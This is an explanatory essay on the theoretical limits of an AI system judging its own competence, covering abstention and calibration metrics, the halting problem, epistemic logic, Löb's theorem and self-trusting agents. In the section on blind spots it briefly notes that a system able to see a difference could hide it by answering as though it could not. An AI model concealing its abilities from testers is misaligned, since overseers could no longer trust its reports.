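# Theoretical limits on an AI system's judgement of its own competence

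## What it means to know where one's competence ends

An AI system will meet some tasks it cannot do. It can attempt such a task anyway, or it can stop, reply "I don't know", or pass the task to someone else. To know when to stop, it has to judge whether a task is within its competence, and that judgement can be wrong. Logicians and computer scientists have proved that no machine can have certain kinds of self-knowledge. Learning theorists have worked out what a system can infer about its own errors from examples, and experimenters have measured how well people and language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to produce more text) predict whether they will succeed. These results are easy to misread, because "knowing one's limits" covers several different abilities, and a proof that rules out one often does not rule out the others.

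### Competence depends on a standard

Here, a system counts as competent on an input if the probability that it answers correctly exceeds a stated threshold, such as 90%. Its competence boundary separates the inputs on which it is competent from the rest. Whoever relies on the answers sets the threshold. A threshold of 90% may be high enough for film recommendations but is far too low for drug doses.

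*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) builds this dependence into its definition for robots and other autonomous systems. An evaluator compares what the system achieves with a standard, in a particular context. The paper uses the example of a driverless truck that delivers doughnuts while avoiding a motorcycle gang that wants to steal them. Carrying bread instead of doughnuts doesn't affect the truck's competence. But the truck may no longer be able to make the same delivery as required if it is also told to save fuel or avoid every pothole, or if hot weather slows its onboard processor, even though its software hasn't changed.

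Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, therefore let a model try each question five times. They count it as capable on open-ended mathematics if any attempt succeeds, but require at least three successes on multiple-choice science because guesses among the options are often right. The choice of rule matters a lot, since a question that the model gets right on 30% of attempts would pass the any-of-five rule 83% of the time and the three-of-five rule 16%.

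The boundary of a system's competence can also move when the system is trained in self-assessment, which means judging whether it can do, or has done, a given task correctly. When the same model does both the assessing and the solving, this training can make it worse at solving. With the crudest training method that Yang and colleagues tried, the models kept on average about a third of their original performance in mathematics.

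### An example with 1,000 questions

Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 800 right. Before releasing any answers, it flags 150 of the 200 wrong ones and 80 of the 800 right ones as doubtful. It withholds all the flagged answers.

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 720 | 50 | 770 |
| Flagged and withheld | 80 | 150 | 230 |

Declining to answer is called abstention. Coverage is the share of inputs that the system answers, here 77%. Selective risk is the error rate among the answers it gives, here 50 out of 770, or 6.5%. Without the flags, the error rate would have been 20%, but the system would also have given 80 more correct answers.

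*Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) sets out the usual notation, in which a function $f$ produces answers and a selector $g$ outputs 1 to answer and 0 to abstain. Coverage is $P(g(x)=1)$, and selective risk is $E[\ell(f(x),y) \mid g(x)=1]$, where $y$ is the right answer and the loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. In practice, $g$ usually compares an uncertainty score with a cut-off. A stricter cut-off can lower the risk but also lowers the coverage.

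Neither number means much alone. A system that replies "I don't know" to everything is useless, even though it makes no errors, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). A score that counts only right answers misleads in the other direction, because it doesn't penalize wrong ones. OpenAI's companion article, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 99% of the questions and got 24% of the full set right, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 48% and got 22% right. The older model's accuracy was two points higher, but its selective risk was 76%, against 54% for the newer one.

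Deferral means that the system abstains and hands the decision to a person or another system. If a person takes over the 230 flagged questions in the example and gets 90% of them right, they make 23 errors, and the total number of errors falls from 200 to 73. If the person gets only about a third of them right, deferral doesn't reduce errors, because the system's own withheld answers were right about as often.

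Another system might also get 800 of the 1,000 answers right but attach 80% confidence to every one. It is perfectly calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. But its confidence can't be used to separate right answers from wrong ones, because any cut-off would accept all 1,000 answers or reject them all.

The constant-confidence system lacks discrimination, the degree to which confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Researchers commonly measure discrimination by the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one, with ties counting half. The constant-confidence system scores 0.5, which is chance level, and the system that flagged 230 answers scores 0.825. The AUROC does not measure calibration, as Kadavath,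 Conerly and colleagues (2022) note in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, so a system can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

Kalai and colleagues observe that a language model can meet their calibration condition with no knowledge of the language, by giving every possible text the same probability. Conversely, *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports that models' probability estimates for individual cases were typically badly calibrated, often uniformly too high or too low. In many tasks, the estimates still helped to decide when to abstain, because the models were more accurate where their estimates were more extreme.

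A model can attempt about the right proportion of questions and still misjudge which ones it can answer. One model that Yang and colleagues trained attempted 82.4% of a set of mathematics questions and could answer 81.8%. But its decisions about whether to attempt each question were right only 79.0% of the time, less often than the 81.8% it would have achieved by attempting them all.

### Predicting, judging and proving

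A system can assess its competence before or after it answers a question. Before answering, it can predict success only from the question and whatever information it holds about itself. Afterwards, it can also use the answer to judge whether it succeeded. Proving that the answer is right also requires an argument that anyone can check without trusting whoever produced it.

Predicting whether one can answer a question is different from being able to check the answer. Someone asked to find two smaller whole numbers whose product is 8,051 may have no idea beforehand whether she will manage, but if she finds 83 and 97, she can confirm them with one multiplication. If she is asked for a distant acquaintance's birthday, she can perhaps say in advance that she is likely to know it, and afterwards how sure she feels of the date, but she can't check it with a similar calculation.

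Kadavath and colleagues distinguish predicting success from judging an answer. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly; its true value is the fraction of the model's sampled answers that are correct. P(True) is the probability that a particular answer is correct. If a model gets a question right six times in ten, the ideal P(IK) is 0.6, while the ideal P(True) is 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. Kadavath and colleagues treat P(True) as a question about the world, even when the model wrote the answer itself, and P(IK) as a question about the model. They concede that the distinction is subtle, since a model that seems to predict its own success may only have learned which questions are hard for everybody.

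Prediction is hard to separate from judgement in experiments. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) wanted models to estimate their chances of success on short programming tasks before attempting them. Some models that could reason at length before replying could have solved the whole task before stating a "prediction", so the experimenters set their reasoning allowance to zero. On longer tasks they asked for a new estimate after every step, which mixes prediction with judgement of the work so far.

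### Must one know the answer to know whether one is right?

A simple argument, if sound, would make most of this inquiry pointless. Finding out whether an answer is right requires comparing it with the right answer. Only someone who already has the right answer can do that, and they don't need to. It would follow that no one can ever recognise their own ignorance.

The argument fails because facts about the answerer, as well as comparison with the right answer, are evidence about whether an answer is right. A person who never learned Hungarian knows from her own past that she cannot translate a Hungarian poem, without comparing her translation with a correct one. OpenAI gives the parallel case of a small model that knows no Māori and can reply "I don't know" to a question in that language.

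The psychologist Matan Mazor argues in *Inference About Absence as a Window Into the Mental Self-Model* (2025) that people can conclude that something is absent only if they believe they would have noticed it had it been there. His example is a shopper looking for a durian, a fruit with a very strong smell. She smells nothing, wonders whether her nose is working, and sniffs a mandarin. Its smell carries no information about durians in the shop, but it shows her that her nose works, so she can now treat the lack of a durian smell as evidence that there are none.

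Memory works in a similar way ("I would have remembered that"), and a false belief about one's own memory can lead to mistakes. Mazor describes experiments in which Strack and colleagues led people to believe that common words are easier to remember than rare ones. They then became more likely to judge that common words were missing from a list they had studied. Because they wrongly expected to remember such words better, they took not remembering one as proof that it hadn't been on the list.

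The simple argument also has some force when knowledge is incomplete. Someone with a year of Hungarian may mistranslate a line and not notice, because they check the translation with the same faulty knowledge they used to produce it. In psychology, a strong version of this idea is the "dual-burden" explanation of the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that on many tasks the least skilled people overestimate themselves the most. According to this explanation, judging a performance takes the same mental resources as performing, so unskilled people lack the resources for both.

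McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022), in *Skill and self-knowledge*, tested the explanation with a matrix reasoning task, a kind of visual puzzle, and rejected it. Poor performers drew on less information when they judged their own answers, but the quality of the judging process was unrelated to how well people performed. This suggests that weak skill reduces the evidence available for self-assessment without disabling the ability to self-assess, though a single task with human subjects settles little about machines.

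### Four meanings of "reliably"

"The system reliably knows its limits" can mean at least four things, and the system that withheld 230 answers does very differently on them.

- It assesses itself correctly on every input. The 50 errors that went out without a flag are 50 failures, and one would have been enough.
- It does so on average over known inputs. If new questions come from the same source as the 1,000, a user can expect a selective risk of around 6.5% and decide whether to accept it.
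- It does so under any distribution shift, meaning any difference between the inputs a system learned from and those it meets in use. Suppose all 50 unflagged errors concerned medieval coins. A user who asks only about coins of that kind gets a wrong answer every time, and never a warning.
- It does so only in the long run. The system may go wrong now, provided that with enough experience its errors stop or become as rare as one likes. Nobody has to name a date.

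An impossibility theorem about self-assessment rules out a particular task under a particular meaning of knowing where one's competence ends. Even if no system can prove all its answers right on every input, a system could still predict its successes very well over familiar questions. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, sort impossibility theorems by mechanism: the limits of deduction, situations that a system's data cannot tell apart, the many hypotheses that fit any finite experience, trade-offs, and the amount of computing required. They conclude that the theorems about deduction rule out 100% guarantees. This limits what a system can guarantee about every input, but does not by itself prevent accurate self-assessment on average.

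### The halting problem

The deductive theorems rest on one short proof and two notions, computable procedures and formal proof systems. A computable procedure is a finite list of instructions that a machine can follow step by step, without insight or luck, using as much time and memory as it needs. Every computer program is one, including a language model together with the software that runs it, if its random draws count as part of the input. A formal proof system consists of axioms and rules of inference so exact that a program can check any proposed proof line by line. A program can therefore list all the system's proofs, one after another. The system is sound if it never proves anything false.

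Some programs finish, while others, such as one that keeps adding 1 to a number, run for ever. The halting problem is to write a single program that takes the text of any program and any input for it, and correctly reports whether that program will finish on that input. No such program can exist, and Alan Turing proved the essentials of this in a paper of 1936–37, though the name "halting problem" dates from the 1950s.

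Suppose a program H can determine whether any program halts on a given input. H always finishes, and it always correctly outputs "halts" or "runs for ever". We can use H to build another program, D. Given the text of a program p, D runs H to determine what p does when it receives its own text as input. D then goes into an endless loop if H outputs "halts", and stops if H outputs "runs for ever".

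When D runs on its own text, it loops if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "runs for ever". H is wrong either way, so it cannot be correct for every program. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument. It uses a system's own description to construct a question that the system must answer wrongly or not at all.

A system that must judge whether its own attempt at a task will ever finish faces a halting question about itself. In 1951 Henry Rice extended the undecidability of halting to every property of what programs do, except those that all programs have or none has. Giving the right answer on every input is such a property, so no program can determine, for every program it is given, whether that program is competent on all inputs.

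The proof requires H to handle every program and always answer. Running a program until it halts is a way to confirm that it halts. This method never gives a false report, but it never finishes on programs that run forever. Practical tools have verified that certain routines in Windows device drivers always return, and the theorem doesn't rule out such tools working on most programs that people write.

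Real computers also have finite memory, which the theorem does not assume. A deterministic machine with finite memory must eventually halt or return to an earlier state and repeat itself, so in principle one could tell that it will never halt by watching for a repeated state. But a machine with a million two-state parts has $2^{1,000,000}$ possible states, a number about 300,000 digits long, which is far too many to wait for it to run through.

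## Knowing that one does not know

A system that always abstained at the right moment would have to know whenever it lacked an answer. Epistemic logic, the logic of knowledge, makes this condition exact. In this logic, $Kp$ means "the agent knows that $p$", where the agent may be a person or a machine. Three principles about $K$ are relevant here.

- Truth: whatever the agent knows is true ($Kp \to p$).
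- Positive introspection: if the agent knows something, it knows that it knows it ($Kp \to KKp$).
- Negative introspection: if the agent does not know something, it knows that it does not know it ($\neg Kp \to K\neg Kp$).

In the usual models, the modeller lists the possible states of the world and specifies which of them the agent considers possible. The agent knows $p$ if $p$ is true in all the states it considers possible. Someone in a windowless room considers both rain and dry weather possible, so she does not know that it is raining. Since she is equally ignorant in both states, she knows that she does not know. All three principles hold if the states fall into separate groups and the agent always considers possible all the states in its current group and no others.

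### One confident mistake is enough

Negative introspection fails whenever a consistent agent wrongly believes that it knows something. Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, gives the example of an investor who believes he knows that a firm is profitable ($p$), when the firm is losing money and hiding it by fraud.

1. Since $p$ is false, the investor does not know $p$.
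2. He believes that he knows $p$.
3. If he knew that he did not know $p$, he would also believe that he did not know it, because knowing something includes believing it.
4. He would then hold two contradictory beliefs, which a consistent agent does not do.
5. So he does not know $p$, and he does not know that he does not know it.

The proof makes no assumptions about computing power or self-reference, and it applies equally to people and machines. The only consistent agents that satisfy negative introspection are those that never mistake a belief for knowledge. The proof doesn't establish how often the mistake must happen. An agent that makes it once in a million questions violates the principle, as does one that makes it every day.

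### Possibilities that never come to mind

The investor had considered whether the firm was profitable, but a person can also fail to know something because the possibility never occurs to him. Economists call this unawareness. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) describes someone who has a house built and doesn't foresee that city regulations might forbid the driveway he wants. He has never thought about the regulations, so he isn't uncertain about them.

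A model that merely drops negative introspection seems to capture unawareness. In an example that Dekel and colleagues adapt from Sherlock Holmes, a dog would have barked at a human intruder and a cat would have howled at a canine one. The night is silent, so there was no intruder. Watson doesn't draw this conclusion from the silence and still considers all three states possible. He does not know that there was a human intruder. He also does not know that he doesn't know this, because he considers it possible that a man broke in, and in that state he would have known from the bark.

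The model still fails when applied to Watson's awareness of his own unawareness. "Watson is unaware of the human intruder" is true only in the state with no intruder, so in the model it is the same event as "there was no intruder". Watson is aware of that event, so the model implies that he is aware of exactly which possibility he is unaware of, which is absurd.

Dekel and colleagues proved that the trouble is general. They assume that an agent who is unaware of an event does not know that it happened, and does not know that she doesn't know. They also assume that she never knows of a specific event that she is unaware of it, and that she is unaware of her own unawareness. Write $U(E)$ for the set of states in which she is unaware of event $E$, and $\Omega$ for the set of all states. Then

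$$U(E) \subseteq U(U(E)) \subseteq \neg K\neg K(U(E)) = \neg K(\Omega).$$

If an agent is unaware of $E$, she is also unaware of her unawareness, so she does not know that she does not know of it. But she never knows that she is unaware of $E$, so it is true in every state that she does not know this. A standard model assumes that an agent knows whatever is true in every state, so she must know that she does not know of her unawareness. This is a contradiction, so she can't be unaware of anything. If the modeller drops that assumption but still assumes that an agent knows whatever follows from what she knows, an agent who is unaware of anything knows nothing.

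Dekel and colleagues trace the problem to the double role of the states, which describe both how the world might be and how the agent thinks it might be. If an agent has never thought of driveway regulations, the states it has in mind should leave them out. In *Interactive Unawareness*, Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004) built a model that allows this by using many state spaces. *Awareness Logic* (2020) explains that the higher spaces have richer vocabularies for describing their states. An agent who reasons in a space with a poorer vocabulary cannot formulate the missing possibility. In an older approach by Fagin and Halpern, the modeller attaches to each agent a list of the sentences it is aware of.

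The 1998 theorem is narrower than its title suggests. Fritz and Lederman (2015), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, point out that its proof needs the assumptions about unawareness to hold in every state, including states that are in the model only to represent what the agent considers possible. They construct a standard model in which the assumptions hold in the state that represents the real situation, and the agent is unaware of something in that state. Their own impossibility result needs a different assumption, that anyone aware of "$p$ and $q$" is aware of $p$ and of $q$. They doubt that this holds for every kind of awareness, and they distinguish between attending to something, having the concepts to think of it, and being able to process it.

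The distinction between inattention and a missing concept matters for a system that should defer. A language model trained on much of what people have written has words for most things, so when it overlooks a possibility, the cause is more likely to be inattention. A question can correct that. Holliday suggests that the investor's overconfidence may come from not having thought of a sophisticated kind of fraud, and that if someone mentioned it, he would see that his checks had not ruled it out. A system can also be cautious in general without being aware of a specific possibility. Dekel and colleagues find it plausible that Watson knows there is something he is unaware of, as long as he can't say what.

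### Why knowledge runs out before competence does

Suppose that tasks come in difficulty levels from 1 to 100 and that a system is competent up to level 70. Even a system that has thought of every relevant possibility may be unable to tell level 70 from level 71. An argument in the philosopher Timothy Williamson's *Knowledge and Its Limits* (2000) implies that such a system cannot always know that it is competent when it is. His example is a person who wakes up freezing and warms so slowly that she notices no change from one millisecond to the next. He concludes that she sometimes feels cold without being in a position to know it. The argument has four premises when applied to the difficulty scale.

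- Whenever the system is competent at a level, it knows that it is competent there.
- If it knows at some level that it is competent, it is also competent one level higher. This is the margin-for-error premise.
- It is competent at level 1.
- It is not competent at level 100.

The premises cannot all be true. Since the system is competent at level 1, it knows that it is, so it is competent at level 2, and so on up to level 100. The last two premises describe the case, so one of the others must be false. Williamson rejects the claim that the system always knows when it is competent.

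The margin-for-error premise rests on the idea that a belief is knowledge only if the believer could not easily have been wrong. Someone who decides out of pure pessimism that her lottery ticket will lose does not know it, even if it does lose, because she would have believed the same about a winning ticket. Likewise, a system that judges itself competent at level 70 but would make the same judgement at level 71, where it would be wrong, is right by luck.

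Berker (2008), in *Luminosity Regained*, objects that this idea does not yield the premise. The idea rules out false beliefs in similar cases, but a system that stops believing in its competence at exactly level 71 has no false beliefs. One could derive the premise by adding that a system which believes itself competent at one level also believes itself competent at the next. But then it would believe itself competent at level 100. This is the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else.

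Srinivasan (2013), in *Are We Luminous?*, replies that a weaker addition is enough. The system only needs to be such that it could easily have held the false belief at level 71. People who judge that a jar of 1,000 marbles holds a lot of marbles are disposed to judge the same of a jar of 999. A machine's cut-off could be similarly accidental. If a different order of training examples would have put the cut-off at 72, the system was lucky to get level 70 right. Berker had already considered such a weakening for the person who feels cold, and argued that applying it repeatedly leads to a possible being that feels as hot as the centre of the sun and believes it feels cold. Srinivasan answers that many small steps can lead to a very remote case, and that remote cases don't threaten ordinary knowledge.

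Berker mainly objects that feeling cold and believing that one feels cold may not be separate things. If a person who reflects carefully believes that she feels cold only when she does feel cold, there is no nearby false belief. Srinivasan responds that the person's confidence still fades gradually, so just after she stops feeling cold she is almost as confident as before, and that confidence is misplaced. Whoever is right about feelings, the objection has little force when applied to competence, because believing that one can solve a problem does not make one able to solve it. The argument about the difficulty scale is therefore more secure than Williamson's original argument.

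It also threatens positive introspection, the principle that whoever knows something is in a position to know that she knows it. *Anti-luminosity* rejects the argument about feeling cold but still finds a counterexample to this principle. To see why the principle can fail, suppose that a system is competent up to level 70 and can judge a task's level only to within five levels. Suppose also that it knows it is competent only if it is competent at every level the task might have. It then knows that it is competent up to level 65 but, by the same rule, knows that it knows this only up to level 60. It knows that it lacks competence only at level 76 and above.

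If this system answers only when it knows that it is competent, it never attempts a task beyond its competence, but it unnecessarily hands over the tasks at levels 66 to 70. The argument does not determine the width of this band, which narrows as the system gets better at judging difficulty. The band matters more when performance falls quickly. If the standard is 90% and the system is right 90.5% of the time at level 70 and 89.5% at level 71, mistaking one level for the other makes almost no difference. The same mistake matters much more if the success rate drops from 95% to 20% between those levels.

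### Differences that a system cannot register

A blind spot is a difference between situations that a system cannot register. A system that can't tell level 70 from level 71, for example, responds to both in the same way. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) builds a theory on such differences. Each system divides its possible inputs, or stimuli, into groups whose members it cannot tell apart. The central assumption is that a stimulus affects a system's output only through what the system perceives of it. If $P(s)$ is what the system perceives of stimulus $s$ and $E$ turns perceptions into outputs, then $P(s_1)=P(s_2)$ implies $E(P(s_1))=E(P(s_2))$.

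A self-report is also an output. Mahran uses the example of an examinee that misreads every 8 as a 3. It gives the same reply to both digits, with the same confidence if it states any, so nothing it says can show when it has misread an 8. This result covers stimuli that the system meets separately. A page with a 3 and an 8 side by side is a third stimulus, and the system may or may not notice that the digits differ.

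Identical reports can still be useful. If someone tells the system that it confuses 3 with 8, it can defer whenever it reads a digit as a 3. It then defers on every misread 8, but also on every real 3. Or, if the two digits are equally common, it can answer "3" with 50% confidence and be perfectly calibrated. In both cases the system relies on information that it could not have obtained by looking at the digits one at a time.

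An observer who can tell the digits apart can supply that information. She shows the system an 8 and a 3 on separate occasions and asks which digit it is. Because the system gives the same answer both times, it must be wrong at least once. She needs finer perception than the system only for this pair, and may be worse at everything else. If the system answers at random instead, its chance of getting both right is at most one in four, and if she shows each digit ten times, its chance of a perfect score is below one in a million. But she has to test the right pair, and the theory does not establish how many tests it takes to find it. A system's report that it cannot tell two digits apart is also no substitute for the test. She can refute a false claim to see a difference, but a system that sees the difference can hide it by answering as though it did not.

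The theory assumes that the system carries no memory from one test to the next and that it either registers a difference or doesn't, whereas real perception is noisy and comes in degrees. It also counts copying as perception, so a language model that can repeat its prompt word for word registers every difference between prompts, and Mahran classes its wrong answers as failures of competence. This limits what the result explains about errors on written questions. The result applies fully when a difference in the world never reaches the prompt. If two patients' notes are identical because a doctor left out one patient's allergy, self-examination will not lead the model to treat the patients differently.

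### Can a process be aware of itself?

Brcic and Yampolskiy report an argument that limits even what a system can be aware of in its own workings. If a process were aware of itself, that awareness would be part of the process, so the process would also have to be aware of the awareness, and so on without end. A finite process cannot hold an infinite series, so no process is aware of itself. From this they derive that every agent has some internal process it is unaware of.

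The argument is not decisive, because a complete self-description need not contain a copy of itself with another copy inside that. Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 shows that a finite program can obtain and use its own full text. For any computable procedure $Q(x,y)$, there is a program $e$ that, given input $y$, computes $Q(e,y)$, with its own text in place of $x$.

Such a program has two parts. Part A only stores a copy of part B's text in memory. Part B reads that copy, writes the instruction that would store it, which is part A, and places that instruction in front of the copy. The memory now holds the whole program, A followed by B. Part B can then count the program's characters or simulate its first thousand steps. There is no regress, because A contains a copy of B alone, and B computes A without storing a copy of it.

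Having its own full source code does not let a program predict everything it will do, because the halting problem remains unsolvable. It also does not let the program prove that its own reasoning is sound, a limit that follows from theorems of Gödel and Löb. A program that tries to find out what it will do by simulating itself to the end must also simulate that simulation, so it never finishes.

The regress arises for a process that tries to keep a complete and current record of all its own steps, because each entry takes at least one further step, which needs its own entry. Such a record is impossible if, as Brcic and Yampolskiy assume, every process uses up resources and awareness may lag only a limited time behind what it tracks. But they define awareness as observing and predicting with a model simpler than the process. A simpler model leaves things out, so it need not include every layer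 of its own monitoring. They also leave open whether several processes could be aware of one another in a circle.

A system usually needs far less than a complete record of its own workings to judge its competence. A program that tallies how often it answers each kind of question correctly has a crude model of itself, and it can use that model to decide when to defer without representing how it updates the tally.

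## Whether a system can prove that its own reasoning is sound

Kurt Gödel in 1931 and Martin Löb in 1955 proved the theorems that prevent a program from proving its own reasoning sound. These theorems apply to formal proof systems that include Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms about adding and multiplying whole numbers. A proof is a string of symbols that numbers can encode, so arithmetic can express the statement "this system has a proof of $P$", abbreviated $\Box P$.

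Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to every such system whose axioms a program can list. If the system is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction such as $0=1$, it cannot prove its own consistency.

A sound system proves nothing false, which is a stronger requirement than consistency. To prove its own soundness, a system would have to prove $\Box P \to P$ ("if the system proves $P$, then $P$ is true") for every statement $P$. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only for the statements it already proves.

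### Löb's proof

The proof needs three facts about provability in these systems.

- If the system proves $A$, it also proves $\Box A$.
- It proves $\Box(A \to B) \to (\Box A \to \Box B)$.
- It proves $\Box A \to \Box\Box A$.

It also needs a self-referential sentence $L$, built by Gödel's method, that is provably equivalent to "if this sentence is provable, then $P$", or $L \leftrightarrow (\Box L \to P)$. Now suppose that the system proves $\Box P \to P$.

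1. By the construction of $L$, the system proves $L \to (\Box L \to P)$.
2. By the first fact, it proves that this implication is provable. Two uses of the second fact then give $\Box L \to (\Box\Box L \to \Box P)$.
3. The third fact gives $\Box L \to \Box\Box L$, so the system proves $\Box L \to \Box P$.
4. Together with the assumption $\Box P \to P$, this gives $\Box L \to P$.
5. But $\Box L \to P$ is equivalent to $L$, so the system proves $L$.
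6. By the first fact, it proves $\Box L$.
7. From steps 4 and 6, it proves $P$.

Gödel's theorem is the special case in which $P$ is $0=1$. Since $0=1$ is false, the statement $\Box(0=1) \to 0=1$ means that the system is consistent, and a system that proves it also proves $0=1$. Such a proof would not be evidence of consistency anyway, because an inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own consistency.

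The same argument applies to the logic of knowledge. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) replaces "the system proves" with "the agent knows". An agent satisfies the three facts if it knows all logical truths, knows whatever follows from its knowledge, and knows what it knows. If it can also form the sentence $L$ about its own knowledge, the harmless-looking principle that whatever it knows is true lets it derive every statement, including false ones. For belief, the principle that the agent's beliefs are consistent is enough to produce the same result. The woman in the windowless room avoids this problem because her model contains only statements about the weather and about what she knows, none of which refers to itself. For agents that can form self-referential sentences, the paper proposes two weaker logics.

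### An agent that wants to approve its successor

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff asked what Löb's theorem implies for an AI that rewrites itself or builds other AIs. A "tiling" agent approves the construction of agents very like itself, so the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor.

Suppose agent A reasons in a proof system T and builds agent B, which also reasons in T but works faster. B takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe. Before switching B on, A wants to prove that whatever B does will be safe.

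Suppose an agent A is considering building an agent B, and both reason in a formal theory T. A can read B's program and prove that if B takes an action, T contains a proof that the action is safe. To conclude that the action is safe, A must also prove that if T proves it safe, then it is safe. By Löb's theorem, A can prove this only for actions that it can already prove safe without B's help. A could check every action B might take, but then it would have little reason to build B. The same problem arises when A considers its own future decisions, since its future self is another agent that reasons in T.

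A can still rely on a proof that B shows it, because A can check each line and reach the conclusion by its own reasoning. Löb's theorem only prevents A from approving in advance all the proofs that B might find.

One way around the obstacle is to give agent A stronger axioms than its successor B. Let $T_1$ be $T_0$ plus the axiom that everything $T_0$ proves is true, let $T_2$ add the same axiom about $T_1$, and so on. An agent that uses $T_{100}$ can approve a successor that uses $T_{99}$, which can approve one that uses $T_{98}$. After a hundred generations, the agent using $T_0$ can't approve a successor. Each successor also has weaker axioms than the agent that built it, even if it is meant to be an improvement.

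Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found a scheme in which all generations share the same axioms. It replaces the fixed level with an unspecified whole number $\kappa$. If the shared system proves a statement about $\kappa$, and $\kappa$ is greater than zero, an agent may infer the same statement about $\kappa - 1$. No agent has to know the value of $\kappa$, so parent and successor can be identical. But trusting a successor always means replacing $\kappa$ with $\kappa - 1$, so the scheme suits only goals that allow this reduction, such as staying safe for a limited number of steps.

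*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) extends the proof system with a predicate for statements that an agent may assert, and restricts the successor to thinking without acting. For a machine that modifies itself, this could mean forbidding it to rewrite certain parts of its code. The machine might then improve its search for proofs, but it could never improve the part that turns conclusions into actions, which would stay as its designers wrote it.

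### Probability instead of proof

An agent might avoid Löb's theorem by treating its future conclusions as probably right. Complete confidence brings the problem back, as the forum post *Trusting Yourself (Formally)* explains. Suppose an agent is certain that it is perfectly calibrated. Then it is certain, in particular, that whatever it believes with probability 1 is true. If it can carry out complicated enough reasoning, Löb's argument leads it to believe any statement whatever with probability 1. The post asks whether an agent that is only 99% confident in itself would be safe. (Bayesian agents have a further difficulty with confidence in their own calibration, which doesn't involve self-reference.)

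In 2013 Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that probabilities can at least describe themselves without contradiction. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) presents their result as a "loophole" in a theorem of Alfred Tarski. Tarski had proved in the 1930s that no consistent system of this kind can define truth for its own sentences, because it could then form the sentence "this sentence is not true". Christiano and his co-authors replaced truth with a probability $P$ and required that, for every sentence $\varphi$ and all fractions $a$ and $b$,

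$$\text{if } a < P(\varphi) < b, \text{ then } P(\text{“}a < P(\varphi) < b\text{”}) = 1.$$

Under this reflection principle, a system is certain about its own probabilities to any finite precision, but not about their exact values. This imprecision prevents the paradox. Take a sentence $G$ equivalent to "the probability of $G$ is less than 1". If $P(G)$ were less than 1, the principle would give probability 1 to the statement that it is less than 1, and so to $G$ itself, which is a contradiction. Therefore $P(G)$ is 1, and $G$ is false although it has probability 1. The principle also gives probability 1 to "$P(G)$ is above 0.999", and to the same statement with any number of further nines. The system therefore treats $P(G)$ as a number below 1 that is closer to 1 than any fraction below 1.

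*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* notes that the proof shows that such probabilities exist but not how to compute them. The principle guarantees that a system has correct beliefs about its own probabilities, but it does not guarantee that those probabilities are accurate or calibrated.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to all the sentences of a formal language and revises them day by day, while a slow theorem prover supplies proved sentences. The probabilities work like market prices. A share in a sentence pays one dollar if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so anyone can buy or sell a share for 50 cents when the probability is 50%. A logical inductor is any sequence of prices from which no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. A strategy is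 efficient if the time needed to compute each day's trades grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days.

The traders also bet on sentences about the inductor's own probabilities. One such sentence is "on day $n$, the inductor gives this sentence a probability below 80%". If its price that day were clearly below 80 cents, the sentence would be true and traders would profit by buying it, and if the price were clearly above, the sentence would be false and they would profit by selling it. As the days pass, the price of such sentences approaches 80 cents, so closely that no efficient trader can tell which side it will fall on.

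The self-trust theorem concerns later probabilities. Very roughly,

$$E_{\text{now}}\big(\varphi \mid P_{\text{later}}(\varphi) > p\big) \gtrsim p.$$

The inductor treats its future probabilities as reliable. Even if it currently gives $\varphi$ a low probability, its probability for $\varphi$, conditional on later giving $\varphi$ a probability of more than 95%, is at least about 95%.

Taken literally, this formula would be false. Let $\varphi$ be the sentence "my probability for this sentence on a given later day will be below one half". If that probability is one half or more, $\varphi$ is false. An inductor that assumes it will be at least one half should therefore give $\varphi$ a probability near 0, and Garrabrant and colleagues show that it does. Their theorem avoids this problem by replacing the sharp condition "above $p$" with a weight that rises gradually from 0 to 1 just above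 $p$. With $p = 1/2$, the weight for $\varphi$ is positive only if $\varphi$ is false. The theorem then implies that the inductor expects a weight of nearly zero, so it doesn't expect its later probability to be noticeably above one half. The inductor trusts its later probabilities in general but can still recognise a question on which they would be wrong.

These guarantees hold only in the limit. The sign $\gtrsim$ allows an error that shrinks to zero as the days pass, and the theorem doesn't specify a date by which the error will be small. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor would still count as one if someone set all its probabilities to zero on the 23rd day. The theorem therefore guarantees nothing to someone who has to rely on its judgement that day. Garrabrant and colleagues also describe their algorithm as impractical, with poor bounds on how fast it converges.

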